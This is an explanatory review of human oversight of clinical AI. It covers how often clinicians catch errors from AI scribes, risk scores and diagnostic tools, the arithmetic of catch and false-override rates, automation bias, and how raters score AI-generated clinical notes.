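# Human oversight of clinical AI: whether clinicians catch errors, and how training, feedback and workflow change that

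## What clinicians are asked to check, and the terms used

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice, a warning, a score or a draft about a particular patient. Some of it is simple and familiar, such as the alert a doctor sees when prescribing two drugs that interact. Newer systems built on machine learning label X-rays, estimate a patient's risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), propose diagnoses and write up consultations. All of these systems make mistakes. The usual safeguard is a clinician who checks the output (whatever the system produces) and then accepts, rejects or changes it. Researchers who study human oversight of clinical AI investigate how often clinicians catch the mistakes at this step, and whether training or a different workflow helps them catch more.

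*Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes how Rebecca Green agreed to let an AI scribe document her first appointment with a urologist. An AI scribe is software that transcribes a consultation and turns it into a note or letter. The urologist then sent Green's family doctor a letter containing the false claim that she was microdosing psychedelic mushrooms and that this could explain earlier bleeding around her kidney. Green had never taken them. She found the passage herself after surgery for kidney stones. At the time, she was receiving compensation for a workplace injury and had reason to fear a record of illegal drug use. The urologist apologised and corrected the correspondence, but could say only that the claim seemed to come from the dictation or transcription process. The error was hard to spot partly because the invented drug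 use was offered as an explanation for her bleeding, so the passage read like something a urologist might write.

"Human in the loop" commonly means that a person checks a system's output before it takes effect, or at least monitors the output and its effects. The urologist, for example, was expected to read a finished letter, notice that one claim had no basis in the conversation, and remove it before sending. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes this as a change in the clinician's role from decision-maker to AI reviewer and "the final filter". Practitioners are responsible for the accuracy and relevance of any record an AI scribe creates, according to *Meeting your professional obligations when using Artificial Intelligence in healthcare*, guidance from the Australian regulator Ahpra.

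Reviewers have to correct AI errors as well as notice them. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy London man in his twenties who was invited to diabetic eye screening. His general practice used an AI tool that suggests summaries of incoming documents to a human reviewer. He had recently been to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but the AI summary listed chest pain, likely angina and Type 2 diabetes, with drug doses and the address of a "Health Hospital" in "Health City". According to a doctor speaking for the health service, the reviewer noticed the mistake and worked on a corrected version, but got distracted and saved the original.

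### Kinds of output and how to check them

An image label is a classification of an image or a mark on part of it, such as a suspected lung cancer on a radiograph. To check it, the clinician looks at the image again. This is the most self-contained kind of review because the evidence is usually all on the screen, but sometimes only an older image or a biopsy can settle whether the label is right. The clinician also has to read the unmarked areas, because a mark in one place doesn't show whether the rest of the image is normal.

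To check a risk score, such as the estimated probability that a patient will develop sepsis, a clinician reviews the vital signs, laboratory results and recent notes in the chart, and usually sees the patient. These checks cannot show whether the score is right or wrong in a single case, because a score of 30% is compatible with the patient either falling ill or staying well. The clinician can still check whether the inputs are correct and whether the chart contains something important that the score leaves out.

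Prescribing alerts are easier to verify because clinicians can check them against a reference work. For *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) built a simulated prescribing system in which each alert linked to the relevant entry in a standard Australian drug handbook. Users could compare the entry with the patient's details and decide whether the warning applied. They could also open the handbook when no alert appeared, but nothing prompted them to do so.

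To check a diagnostic suggestion, a clinician has to repeat some of the diagnostic work. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had Google's chatbot AMIE interview patients by text up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. The treating clinician then received the transcript, a summary and a list of possible diagnoses. A clinician can compare the summary with the transcript in a few minutes. Judging the list takes more work, because a text chat includes no physical examination and contains only what the patient thought to type. The researchers themselves had to wait until eight weeks after the visit, when they took the final diagnosis in the patient's chart as the correct one.

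Drafted notes and messages require the reader to trace statements to a source. For a scribe's note the source is a conversation, which the clinician must remember or look up in the transcript. Errors in such notes come in several forms, and they are not equally easy to see:

- A word changes. Avant's *AI scribes in practice*, a collection of doctors' experiences from an Australian medical insurer, includes olmesartan in place of irbesartan (two blood-pressure drugs) and a breast cancer recorded on the wrong side.
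- A negation disappears. In a case from England that Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports, a test result of "null demyelination" lost its first word, and the patient appeared to have the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis.
- Something appears from nowhere, which is what people in the field call a hallucination. Another note in Stanciuc's report recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, which that doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.
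- Something goes missing, such as a consultant's instruction to seek a repeat prescription for migraine medication.

The missing instruction is probably the hardest of these to catch. *For the record*, a review of research on scribes, explains that the reader has to recognise what is absent, whereas other errors leave something on the page to correct. To check that a note is complete, a clinician has to go back to the conversation and ask what the note should contain, even after finding every sentence in it true. The New South Wales Health Professional Councils Authority's *Why AI scribes still need human oversight* (2025) asks doctors to review for accuracy, completeness and hallucinations every time, and warns that they may need to rearrange their working day to make time for this.

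Some hospitals have tested language models that draft replies to patients' messages inside the record system for a clinician to edit and send. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers these pilots. The clinician has to check the draft's facts against the chart and judge whether the advice suits the patient and answers the question.

### Approval, live supervision and audit

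What a clinician can achieve by checking depends on when they check. Under approval, nothing takes effect until a clinician formally agrees to it, which is called the sign-off. Penn Medicine, a US hospital system, promises patients in its *Ambient documentation FAQs* that their care team reviews and approves every scribe note before it enters the record. Utah began its pilot of AI prescription renewals in the same way. Software from the company Doctronic handles requests to renew drugs that a clinician has already prescribed. In Phase 1, a licensed practitioner must authorise every renewal, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

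Under live supervision, by contrast, the system keeps running unless somebody stops it. In the AMIE study, a physician watched each chat through a shared screen, out of the patient's sight, with instructions to interrupt on any of four grounds: an immediate concern about harm to the patient or others, significant distress caused by the interaction, potential for clinical harm, or a request from the patient to end the session. Smaller errors and hallucinations went uncorrected until the chat ended, when the physician immediately discussed them with the patient. The clinician who later saw the patient and reviewed the chat's output was always a different doctor.

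An audit reviews outputs after they have taken effect, and often only some of them. Utah's pilot is supposed to move toward this kind of review. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes the plan as real-time review for the first 250 patients and retrospective review for the next 1,000. Fortune (2026) reports a somewhat different version from the company, in which doctors review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication and then a random 10% of interactions. When the pilot's first five months of results came out in May 2026, it was still in the first phase, with doctors in the loop, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

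An audit protects the patient whose output was wrong only if the reviewer finds the error before it causes harm. Audits are useful mainly for finding faults that recur, but a small sample can miss those too. Suppose one renewal in 200 is wrong and a doctor reviews 100 out of every 1,000. About five errors occur, and even a doctor who recognises every error on sight has about a 61% chance of finding none of them. However, an auditor can compare many cases side by side, which a clinician signing one note at a time cannot do. A hospital can also combine the two methods, using approval for the riskiest outputs and audit for the rest.

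### Terms for error and reliance

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Error of commission | The clinician follows wrong advice | A false alert warns against a safe antibiotic, and the doctor leaves it off the prescription |
| Error of omission | The clinician misses a problem that the system did not flag | No alert appears for two drugs that interact, and the doctor prescribes both |
| Automation bias | Accepting an automated output without the scrutiny the case calls for | A doctor signs a drafted discharge summary after reading the first few lines |
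| Under-reliance | Rejecting or ignoring outputs that are correct | After a week of false alarms, a nurse dismisses a warning about a patient who does have sepsis |
| False override | Replacing a correct output with a wrong decision | A radiologist deletes the mark on a real fracture and reports a normal film |
| Calibrated reliance | Following the system where it is right and departing from it where it is wrong | A dermatologist accepts the label "melanoma" on a melanoma and rejects it on a harmless mole |
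| Catch rate | The share of wrong outputs that the clinician rejects or corrects | Ten drafted notes contain a wrong dose and the doctor corrects seven, a catch rate of 70% |
| Unaided baseline | How well the same clinicians do without the AI system | Radiologists read a comparable set of films with the software switched off |

Automation bias describes how a person works, while errors of commission and omission are results that researchers can count. Lyell and colleagues use a well-known definition of the bias, in which automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Researchers can't see that replacement happen, and errors alone don't reveal it, because a doctor may sign a correct note without reading it, or check everything carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion. They therefore usually infer the bias by comparison. In the prescribing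 experiment, each participant worked through some scenarios with correct alerts, some with incorrect alerts and some with none. The scenarios without alerts served as the baseline, because people miss some dangerous prescriptions even without software, and researchers attribute only the additional misses to the system.

Studies use "omission" differently. Lyell and colleagues counted it as an omission error when a participant overrode a correct alert and prescribed the dangerous drug anyway, since the prescribing error went through. In the table, this is a false override. In work on scribes, "omission" also refers to content missing from the draft. The missing migraine instruction was an omission by the software, and it became an omission error by the clinician once the clinician signed the note without restoring it.

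Judging whether reliance is calibrated requires the rate of false overrides as well as the catch rate. A clinician who rejected every output would have a catch rate of 100% but would also reject all the correct ones. Rejecting a wrong yes-or-no label automatically gives the right one, but rejecting an error in text does not, since a doctor can replace a wrong dose in a note with another wrong dose.

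### Two tests of success

Oversight has two plausible standards. A clinician working with the AI should do better than the AI alone; otherwise the review adds cost without improving accuracy. The clinician should also do no worse with the AI than without it, since otherwise patients would be better off without the system. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) state both standards in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, an experiment with heart sounds, but join them with "or", so meeting either one may count as success. Requiring both is safer, as an invented example shows. Suppose that clinicians working unaided correctly classify 85 of 100 X-rays as normal or abnormal.

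| AI alone: correct | Wrong outputs caught | Correct outputs falsely overridden | Clinician with AI: correct | Beats AI alone? | At least as good as clinician alone (85)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 90 | 93 | Yes | Yes |
| 90 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 87 | No | Yes |
| 60 | 24 of 40 | 2 of 60 | 82 | Yes | No |

The catch rate is 60% in every row. In the last row, the clinicians correct 24 of a poor system's errors but still do worse than they would have without it. A hospital that compared their results only with the AI's would count this as a success. In the middle row, the clinicians do better with a good system than they would alone, but their interventions make the system's results worse.

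As AI systems improve, it also becomes harder for a clinician and an AI together to outperform the AI alone. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and the clinician catches a share *c* of its errors and falsely overrides a share *f* of its correct outputs, then together they are right in *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c* of cases, which exceeds *a* only if *c*/*f* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the catch rate has to be more than nine times the false override rate. At 99%, it has to be more than 99 times as high, so even a clinician who caught every error would have to falsely override fewer than one in 99 correct outputs.

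Both comparisons are harder to make for drafted text, because a note is rarely just right or wrong and some errors matter more than others. A missing "not" matters more than a misspelt street. The unaided baseline is the note the doctor would have typed or dictated, and those notes contain errors too. One doctor in Avant's collection warned that scribes mishear and hallucinate and need careful checking, then added, "But so did my dictated reports in the past."

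## What theory predicts when a person checks a machine

### The arithmetic of review

The earlier formula for the accuracy of a clinician and an AI together also gives their error rate. With *e* for the machine's error rate, and *c* and *f* again for the catch rate and the false override rate, the final error rate is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

provided that the reviewer repairs every caught error correctly. The review helps only if *ce* is greater than *f*(1 − *e*).

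Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 (5%) are wrong. A reviewer who catches 40% of the errors corrects 20 and leaves 30. If the same reviewer also wrongly overrides 3% of the 950 correct outputs, that adds 28.5 errors, and the total rises from 50 to 58.5. Even a low false override rate can outweigh the corrections because there are 19 times as many correct outputs as wrong ones. At this false override rate, the reviewer would have to catch more than 57% of the errors to reduce the total.

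If the system is wrong 1% of the time, 1,000 cases contain 10 errors to find. A reviewer who falsely overrides 1% of the correct outputs adds 9.9 new errors, so they have to catch more than 99% of the system's errors to lower the total. As the system's error rate falls, the possible gain from review shrinks while the possible damage stays almost the same, so a reviewer can go from useful to harmful without changing how they review. For example, someone who catches 60% of errors and falsely overrides 1% of correct outputs lowers the error count if the system is wrong more than about 1.6% of the time, and raises it below that.

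Even a low catch rate produces a net gain if the reviewer overrides rarely and on good grounds. A doctor who changes a drafted prescription only when the chart lists an allergy to the drug will almost never spoil a correct one. Some formal models leave out false overrides altogether. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) gives the final accuracy as 1 − *e*(1 − *c*) in the notation used here, so review can never do harm. Leaving them out is reasonable for comparing a dose with a chart, but much less so for deciding whether a faint shadow on an X-ray is a tumour.

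### Why people catch less when errors are rare

Human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, gives reasons to expect the catch rate to fall as errors become rarer, rather than stay fixed as assumed so far. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic statement of this idea, discusses operators in automated industrial plants. Citing earlier vigilance experiments, Bainbridge argued that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Automatic alarms therefore have to detect unlikely faults, which leaves open who notices when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge also pointed out that companies install a control system because it does the job better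 than the operator, and then ask the operator to judge whether it is doing the job well.

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experimental literature in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that people monitor automation poorly when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete for their attention. Clinicians on most hospital wards work under these conditions. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* accordingly predicts that clinicians are least likely to catch errors when the system has been generally reliable, when they are handling several tasks and when they are at the end of a shift.

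People miss rare targets even when they set their own pace, as a doctor signing notes can within the limits of the day. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory search task in which participants missed 7% of targets that appeared half the time, 16% of those that appeared 10% of the time and 30% of those that appeared 1% of the time.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found the same pattern among specialists. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal screening work of 14 radiologists. With these included, about 1% of cases had cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single laboratory session, knowing it was a study. The clinic missed 30% of the cancers, while the six missed 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory.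 All six found seven of the 15 that the clinic had missed. The two settings differed in more than prevalence, so rarity may not explain the whole gap, though radiologists would presumably try harder with patients they believed were real, which would narrow the gap.

The radiologists also raised fewer false alarms in the clinic (20% against 27%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Evans and colleagues interpret the pattern as a shift of criterion, in which people want stronger evidence before they report a target that is rare. If clinicians treat AI errors in the same way, a more reliable system will lower both their catch rate and their false override rate. A drop in the catch rate alone would then not show that review has become less useful, because that depends on which of the two rates falls faster.

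Lower vigilance also has an economic explanation. Yin and colleagues model a reviewer who is paid for correct results and whose effort nobody can observe. Suppose careful reading takes $1 worth of effort per output and catches half of the errors. To make that effort worthwhile, the bonus for a correct result must be at least $40 when 5% of outputs are wrong, and at least $200 when 1% are. Yin and colleagues prove that the required pay grows without limit as errors become rarer, under any scheme based only on observed accuracy. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of related research by Bastani and Cachon, adds that an organisation may rationally prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged, or one with predictable weaknesses because people know where to look. Clinicians are not usually paid for each correct note, and they have professional and legal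 reasons to be careful. The model still explains why an instruction to check everything becomes harder to follow as checks find fewer errors.

As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose that the organisation plant errors in a small share of outputs and pay the reviewer a bonus for each one corrected, so that the reward for effort no longer depends on how often the machine fails by itself. Bainbridge had warned against artificially raising the failure rate, since operators would stop trusting the system. A hospital would also have to make sure that no planted error reached a patient. A visible failure may sharpen attention only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a small non-clinical study of people overseeing AI agents, participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task had come in between.

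Theory predicts that clinicians will catch a smaller share of errors as AI systems improve and become familiar. It also predicts that experiments will overstate the share caught in practice, because researchers make errors much more common than they are in care. A study with only one error in every 200 outputs would need a very large number of readings.

### When clinician and model fail on the same cases

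Even a fully attentive clinician can catch a machine's error only if they can tell, from what they know or can find out, that the machine is wrong. How many errors they catch therefore depends on their accuracy on the cases the machine gets wrong, which may be far lower than their overall accuracy.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that hospitals measure this before they adopt a language model. Its main measure is the double-fault rate, the share of cases that clinician and model both get wrong, reported with a correlation coefficient. Clinicians first record a diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's output. The hospital then runs a fixed version of the model on the same information and scores both answers against a reference standard chosen in advance. The table sorts the paper's invented example of 1,000 cases into the four possible outcomes.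 The numbers in brackets are those expected if the errors were independent.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician right** | 845 (837) | 60 (68) |
| **Clinician wrong** | 80 (88) | 15 (7) |

The clinicians are wrong in 95 of the 1,000 cases and the model in 75. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 7 cases (0.71%). Both are actually wrong in 15, about 2.1 times as many. The clinicians are right in 90.5% of all cases but in only 80% (60 of 75) of the cases the model gets wrong. The correlation between their errors is only about 0.10, so a hospital that looked at that figure alone could easily think the overlap negligible.

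Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital reject a model if the double-fault rate, the share of cases that both clinician and model get wrong, is too far above the rate expected if their errors were independent. The limit might be 1.2 times that rate, for example, and lower for cases where an error would do serious harm. The model must also be accurate enough on its own. The first audit shows only what clinicians could catch, so the hospital should repeat it with clinicians using the model, and again after every significant version change. Where clinician and model disagree, an independent second clinician should decide.

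The proposal is hard to carry out because it needs very large audits. By the paper's calculation, a pair whose errors were independent would pass the 1.2 test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals can establish the correct answer for 20,000 cases, let alone repeat this after each update. The double-fault rate is also a coarse measure, because it counts every case in which both are wrong, even if their answers differ. When the clinician suspects pneumonia and the model suggests heart failure in a patient who has a blood clot in the lung, both are wrong, but their disagreement is a reason to look again.

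The paper contains no data of its own, and Amoei and colleagues know of no published four-cell count from a hospital's own cases. They cite mixed evidence on whether clinicians and AI make the same errors. In a comparison on 2,133 written cases, physicians' errors differed from those of language models more than the models' errors differed from one another. In mammography, however, lesions that are difficult for radiologists tend to be difficult for AI too. Errors can also stop being independent once the clinician and the AI interact. In 58 cases sampled from a randomised trial, the model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, and 3% when it answered first. The model's output also influences clinicians, so Amoei and colleagues want them to commit to a judgment before they see it.

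Developers can sometimes prevent more missed cancers by improving software on the cases that readers also find difficult, even if those cases are rare. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) models this for software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. In its illustrative numbers, 90% of cancers are easy and 10% are difficult. Readers miss 18% of easy cancers when the software fails to mark them and 14% when it marks them, so the marks make little difference. For difficult cancers, the figures are 90% and 40%. Overall, readers using the software miss 18.9% of cancers. Cutting the software's failures on easy cancers to a tenth lowers this to 18.7%, while the same improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%. Developers who looked only at the software's average accuracy would choose the less useful improvement,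 because easy cancers count for more in the average.

Adding a second human reader may not help either, because people share biases. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells, and majority votes of seven people missed even more.

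### What the simple models leave out

The error formula counts every mistake equally, however severe. In the screening service that Evans and colleagues studied, about 0.3% of women normally have cancer, and the radiologists recalled 20% of the healthy test cases. A rule of never recalling anybody would make far fewer errors. Screening makes sense only because a missed cancer is far worse than an unnecessary second appointment. For the same reason, a reviewer who often queries correct outputs can be worth having if they occasionally stop a fatal dose.

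**Time.** *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes that review is worthwhile if it reduces the error rate by more than the cost of a review divided by the loss from an error. If review lowers the error rate from 5% to 3%, for example, it is worthwhile only when an error costs more than 50 times as much as a review.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who chooses how long to check each AI draft. Suppose that an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, and wastes 600 minutes if it slips through. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. Above that threshold, a reviewer who knows the true error rate spends less time on a better system's drafts and lets errors through at the same 0.85% rate. Better AI therefore makes the work faster but no more accurate, and some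 loss of vigilance is sensible. But a reviewer who believes that a fairly poor system is ten times as reliable as it is saves about 12 minutes of checking per draft, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes. Lijo tested parts of the model only on an AI reviewer, so nobody yet knows whether clinicians behave this way.

A reviewer who spots an error may not fix it. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) tracked clinical AI systems through the steps of a case that followed an error. Structured corrections resolved 67% to 79% of first errors by the next step, depending on the source of the cases, while simply rejecting the output resolved 16% to 32%. However, new potential harm followed 28% to 33% of structured corrections, a higher rate than after simple rejections. If only three quarters of caught errors are repaired correctly, the reviewer in the first example needs to catch 76% of errors instead of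 57%, even before counting new harm.

**Changes in behaviour.** The most disputed question is whether people relax so much that a better system leads to worse results. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, reported in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 résumés. Those who received better AI recommendations made less effort and were less accurate than those who received poorer ones. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) uses a simulation to predict the opposite. In the simulation, raising the AI's accuracy from 70% to 90% makes a novice nurse on a complex task more likely to follow it (94%, up from 88%), but errors fall from about 26% to 9%. These figures are only illustrative, because the simulation's link between accuracy and reliance comes from laypeople predicting the outcomes of speed dates.

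The two results are compatible. Ignoring false overrides, if a system's errors fall from 50 to 20 per 1,000 and the reviewer's catch rate falls from 80% to 40%, the number of missed errors rises from 10 to 12. But a reviewer who caught only 40% of the original system's errors missed 30, and would miss at most 20 with the better system, even by approving everything unread. Complacency can therefore cancel out an improvement this large only if reviewers were catching most of the errors before the improvement.

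## How clinicians score AI output with numbers and with written judgments

To measure how many AI errors clinicians catch, researchers need to know which outputs were wrong. A biopsy can show whether the AI was right about a mark on a mammogram, but no test can show whether a drafted note is right, so researchers have other clinicians compare the note with the consultation and record what they find. The measured catch rate for generated text therefore depends on how well these raters judge the notes.

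Raters can express their judgment in numbers by counting errors, grading their severity or marking the output on a scale. Many use a rubric, a written list of criteria, so that everyone marks the same things. Raters can also express their judgment in words by sorting errors into kinds, writing down why something is wrong, and meeting to discuss the cases on which they disagree.

### What numbers miss and what comments miss

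A rater who counted errors in the urologist's letter about psychedelic mushrooms would find one false claim, and could grade its severity by how it might affect the patient's later care. Neither score would show that the invented drug use was easy to believe because it also seemed to explain her bleeding, so the rater would have to explain that in writing.

An average score doesn't show whether the notes had many slight flaws or a few serious ones. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening*, a review of AI scribes in practice, covers an evaluation in which raters scored 35 notes from a service that had handled 303,266 encounters. The notes averaged 4.6 out of 5 for accuracy. That could mean that 14 notes had a slight flaw and scored 4, or that 31 were perfect and four scored 1 or 2. A sample of 35 can also easily miss a rare but dangerous error. In another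 study in the same review, clinicians complained in their own words that the scribe "inserted odd things that only a computer could do" and called a patient's wife "the adult female in the room".

Comments have the opposite weakness. The remark about the wife doesn't show how often the scribe wrote such things, and clinicians probably comment more readily on strange wording than on a plausible wrong dose. Researchers can partly make up for this by sorting comments into themes and counting them. Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, collected 4,010 comments from 15 clinicians who also scored AI outputs on a scale. On answers to pharmacists' continuing-education questions, the most common theme, with 73 comments, was that the answer left out something the clinician expected. A low score for completeness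 would also have shown that something was missing, but not what it was.

Discussing disputed cases can show why raters disagree. If one rater overlooked a line in the transcript, the other can resolve the disagreement by pointing it out. If they disagree about whether a missing alcohol history matters in a patient with a sprained ankle, a senior colleague can impose an answer, but then the final label doesn't show that competent doctors differ. Studies can avoid this by publishing the original ratings along with the final decision.

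### An annotation method step by step

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, combined counts, grades and written reasons in what they believe is the largest manual evaluation of AI-generated clinical notes. They ran 18 experiments, most with a different prompt or workflow for the language model GPT-4. Each experiment produced notes for 25 transcripts, nearly all from mock primary care consultations. Across the 450 pairs of transcripts and notes, transcripts averaged 110 sentences and notes averaged 29.

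Two doctors from a pool of 50 reviewed each note alongside its transcript. They first checked whether the transcript supported each sentence of the note, and labelled unsupported sentences as hallucinations. Then they checked which sentences of the transcript were clinically relevant, and counted any that were missing from the note as omissions. The software highlighted the closest match in the other document, so the doctors did not have to search for it.

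The two doctors graded an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected, and as minor otherwise. They explained each label in free text. When they disagreed, a senior clinician with more than 20 years of experience decided. The research team then estimated the risk from the major errors with a method adapted from the certification of medical devices. The method combines how often an error occurs with how much harm it could do, on a scale from inconveniencing one patient to causing several deaths.

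The method divides hallucinations into four types. The examples in the table are invented.

| Type | What the note does | Example | Number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | States something that has no basis in the transcript | Gives a blood pressure that nobody measured | 82 |
| Negation | Denies a clinically relevant fact | Records "no chest pain" for a patient who reported it | 56 |
| Contextual | Mixes topics that have nothing to do with each other | Lists an old knee injury as part of the history of a cough | 33 |
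| Causality | Supplies a cause that the transcript does not support | Blames stress for headaches that the doctor left unexplained | 20 |

Omissions fall into three groups: information about the current problem, the patient's background (past illnesses, medication, family and social history), and the explanations and plan.

The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and graded 84 of them (44%) as major. They found omissions in 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) and graded 286 (16.7%) as major. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm. That is true of each single error, but there were more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. Because the two rates have different denominators, it is easier to compare the errors per note, which were about 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions. The omission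 rate would be higher as a share of relevant sentences, because the 49,590 include everything anybody said. A clinician who signs such notes therefore faces mostly omissions, which can't be seen in the note itself.

Counting errors let the researchers compare prompts in a way that reading comments could not. A revised prompt cut major omissions from 24 to 10 across 25 consultations. It also cut major hallucinations from 4 to 1, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance. Another workflow, which had the model extract a list of facts before writing, produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, more than a quarter of all those in the study. In another experiment, notes written by clinicians had slightly more hallucinations than the model's and fewer omissions. The overall hallucination rate of 1.47% therefore depends on which experiments the researchers chose to run, and is not an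 estimate of how often commercial AI scribes hallucinate.

All the authors worked for Tortus AI, which has its own note-writing product, and the study used the company's existing prompts as the baseline. The company's senior clinicians settled disputes between reviewers. Grading a disputed error as minor would have improved the company's results, and the main text does not report how often reviewers disagreed or which way the senior clinicians decided.

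The article's most favourable claim, that the best prompts beat human note-taking, relies on an earlier study that found one error and four omissions per human-written note. Notes from the two best prompts had about 3.4 and 2.2 omissions each, including minor ones, but different raters did the counting in the two studies.

### Rubrics for outputs that have no transcript

Comparing sentences works for a note because the consultation determines what the note should contain. An answer to a clinical question has no such source, so raters have to judge it against their own knowledge. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, reviewed 71 studies in which people rated answers this way. Most used simple rating scales, home-made rubrics or a mixture of methods, and only two relied on a validated instrument alone. Twenty-two studies had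 one or two raters. Some studies used the same word for different things, such as "usefulness" for relevance, completeness or clarity, and five did not define their criteria. Raters assessed whether an answer could cause harm in only two of the 26 studies of clinical uses.

Several groups have tried to standardise such ratings. In 2024, Tam and colleagues published the QUEST framework, which has five dimensions: quality of information, understanding and reasoning, expression, safety, and the confidence the answer inspires. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that QUEST users still have to write the scoring criteria for their own task. Two hospitals could therefore both follow QUEST and produce scores that can't be compared.

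*HealthBench from OpenAI*, by liminalmd, describes how 262 physicians helped OpenAI build a set of 5,000 health conversations, each with its own rubric. Criteria written for a single case can be very concrete. Raters will find it easier to agree on whether an answer tells the patient to call an ambulance than on whether it is "safe". But a physician has to write new criteria for every case, so this approach suits a fixed test better than checks on a clinic's daily notes.

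OMNI, a rubric that Cornelisse and colleagues published in October 2026, falls between numerical scores and written judgments. It has ten items that apply to any output: accuracy, safety, recognition of uncertainty, completeness, clarity, empathy, awareness of context, referencing, following instructions and avoiding coerciveness. Assessors give each item one of four grades from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral grade, or mark it as not applicable. They first imagine what an expert would have produced, then start at the lowest grade and move up only as far as the output meets the criteria, so the most serious flaw determines the grade. A letter with nine correct doses and one dangerous one should therefore score badly on safety, whereas averaging would hide the error.

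Fifteen clinicians tried OMNI on 250 outputs, including answers to patients' questions on Reddit, health images and videos, and letters between doctors. Two assessors gave the same output the same grade on an item in only 30.8% to 53.4% of comparisons, depending on the type of task. Some of these disagreements were only about degree. When the researchers merged the two positive grades and the two negative ones, agreement rose to between 59.3% and 79.6%. On the task with the lowest agreement, about four in ten pairs of ratings still differed on whether the output was good or bad, or on whether the item applied. Difficulty imagining the expert answer may be part of the reason, as eight of the 15 assessors said they were only "somewhat confident" that they could form one.

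These clinicians disagreed about scores even though a panel of 23 experts had raised no objection to the items. Agreement on what to score also does not guarantee consistent scores with *The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care*, a rubric with six domains and 21 subitems. Panellists from 12 countries and regions reached an average agreement of 89.3% on the domains and 85.7% on the subitems. Two intensive-care doctors could still both consider "precision" essential and give the same recommendation different marks for it.

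### Agreement beyond chance

When two doctors read the same notes and decide whether each one contains a major error, they will often agree by chance, so the raw percentage of agreement can be misleading.

| | Doctor B: major error | Doctor B: no major error |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor A: major error** | 1 | 5 |
| **Doctor A: no major error** | 5 | 89 |

They agree on 90 of the 100 notes. But each doctor flags only six notes, so they would agree on most of them even if they flagged at random. Both would flag a note with a probability of 0.06 × 0.06, and both would pass it with a probability of 0.94 × 0.94, which together make 88.7%. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of chance-corrected agreement, expresses how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters fill:

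κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this case kappa = (0.900 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Now suppose errors are common. Both doctors flag 45 notes, both pass another 45, and each again flags five that the other passes. They still agree on 90% of the notes, but chance agreement is only 50%, so kappa is 0.80.

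The low value reflects real disagreement. The doctors in the table flagged 11 notes between them but agreed on only one, so each would give a different list of notes with major errors. Percent agreement becomes more misleading as errors become rarer. If two reviewers each marked 1.47% of sentences at random, the hallucination rate that Asgari and colleagues found, they would agree on 97.1% of sentences.

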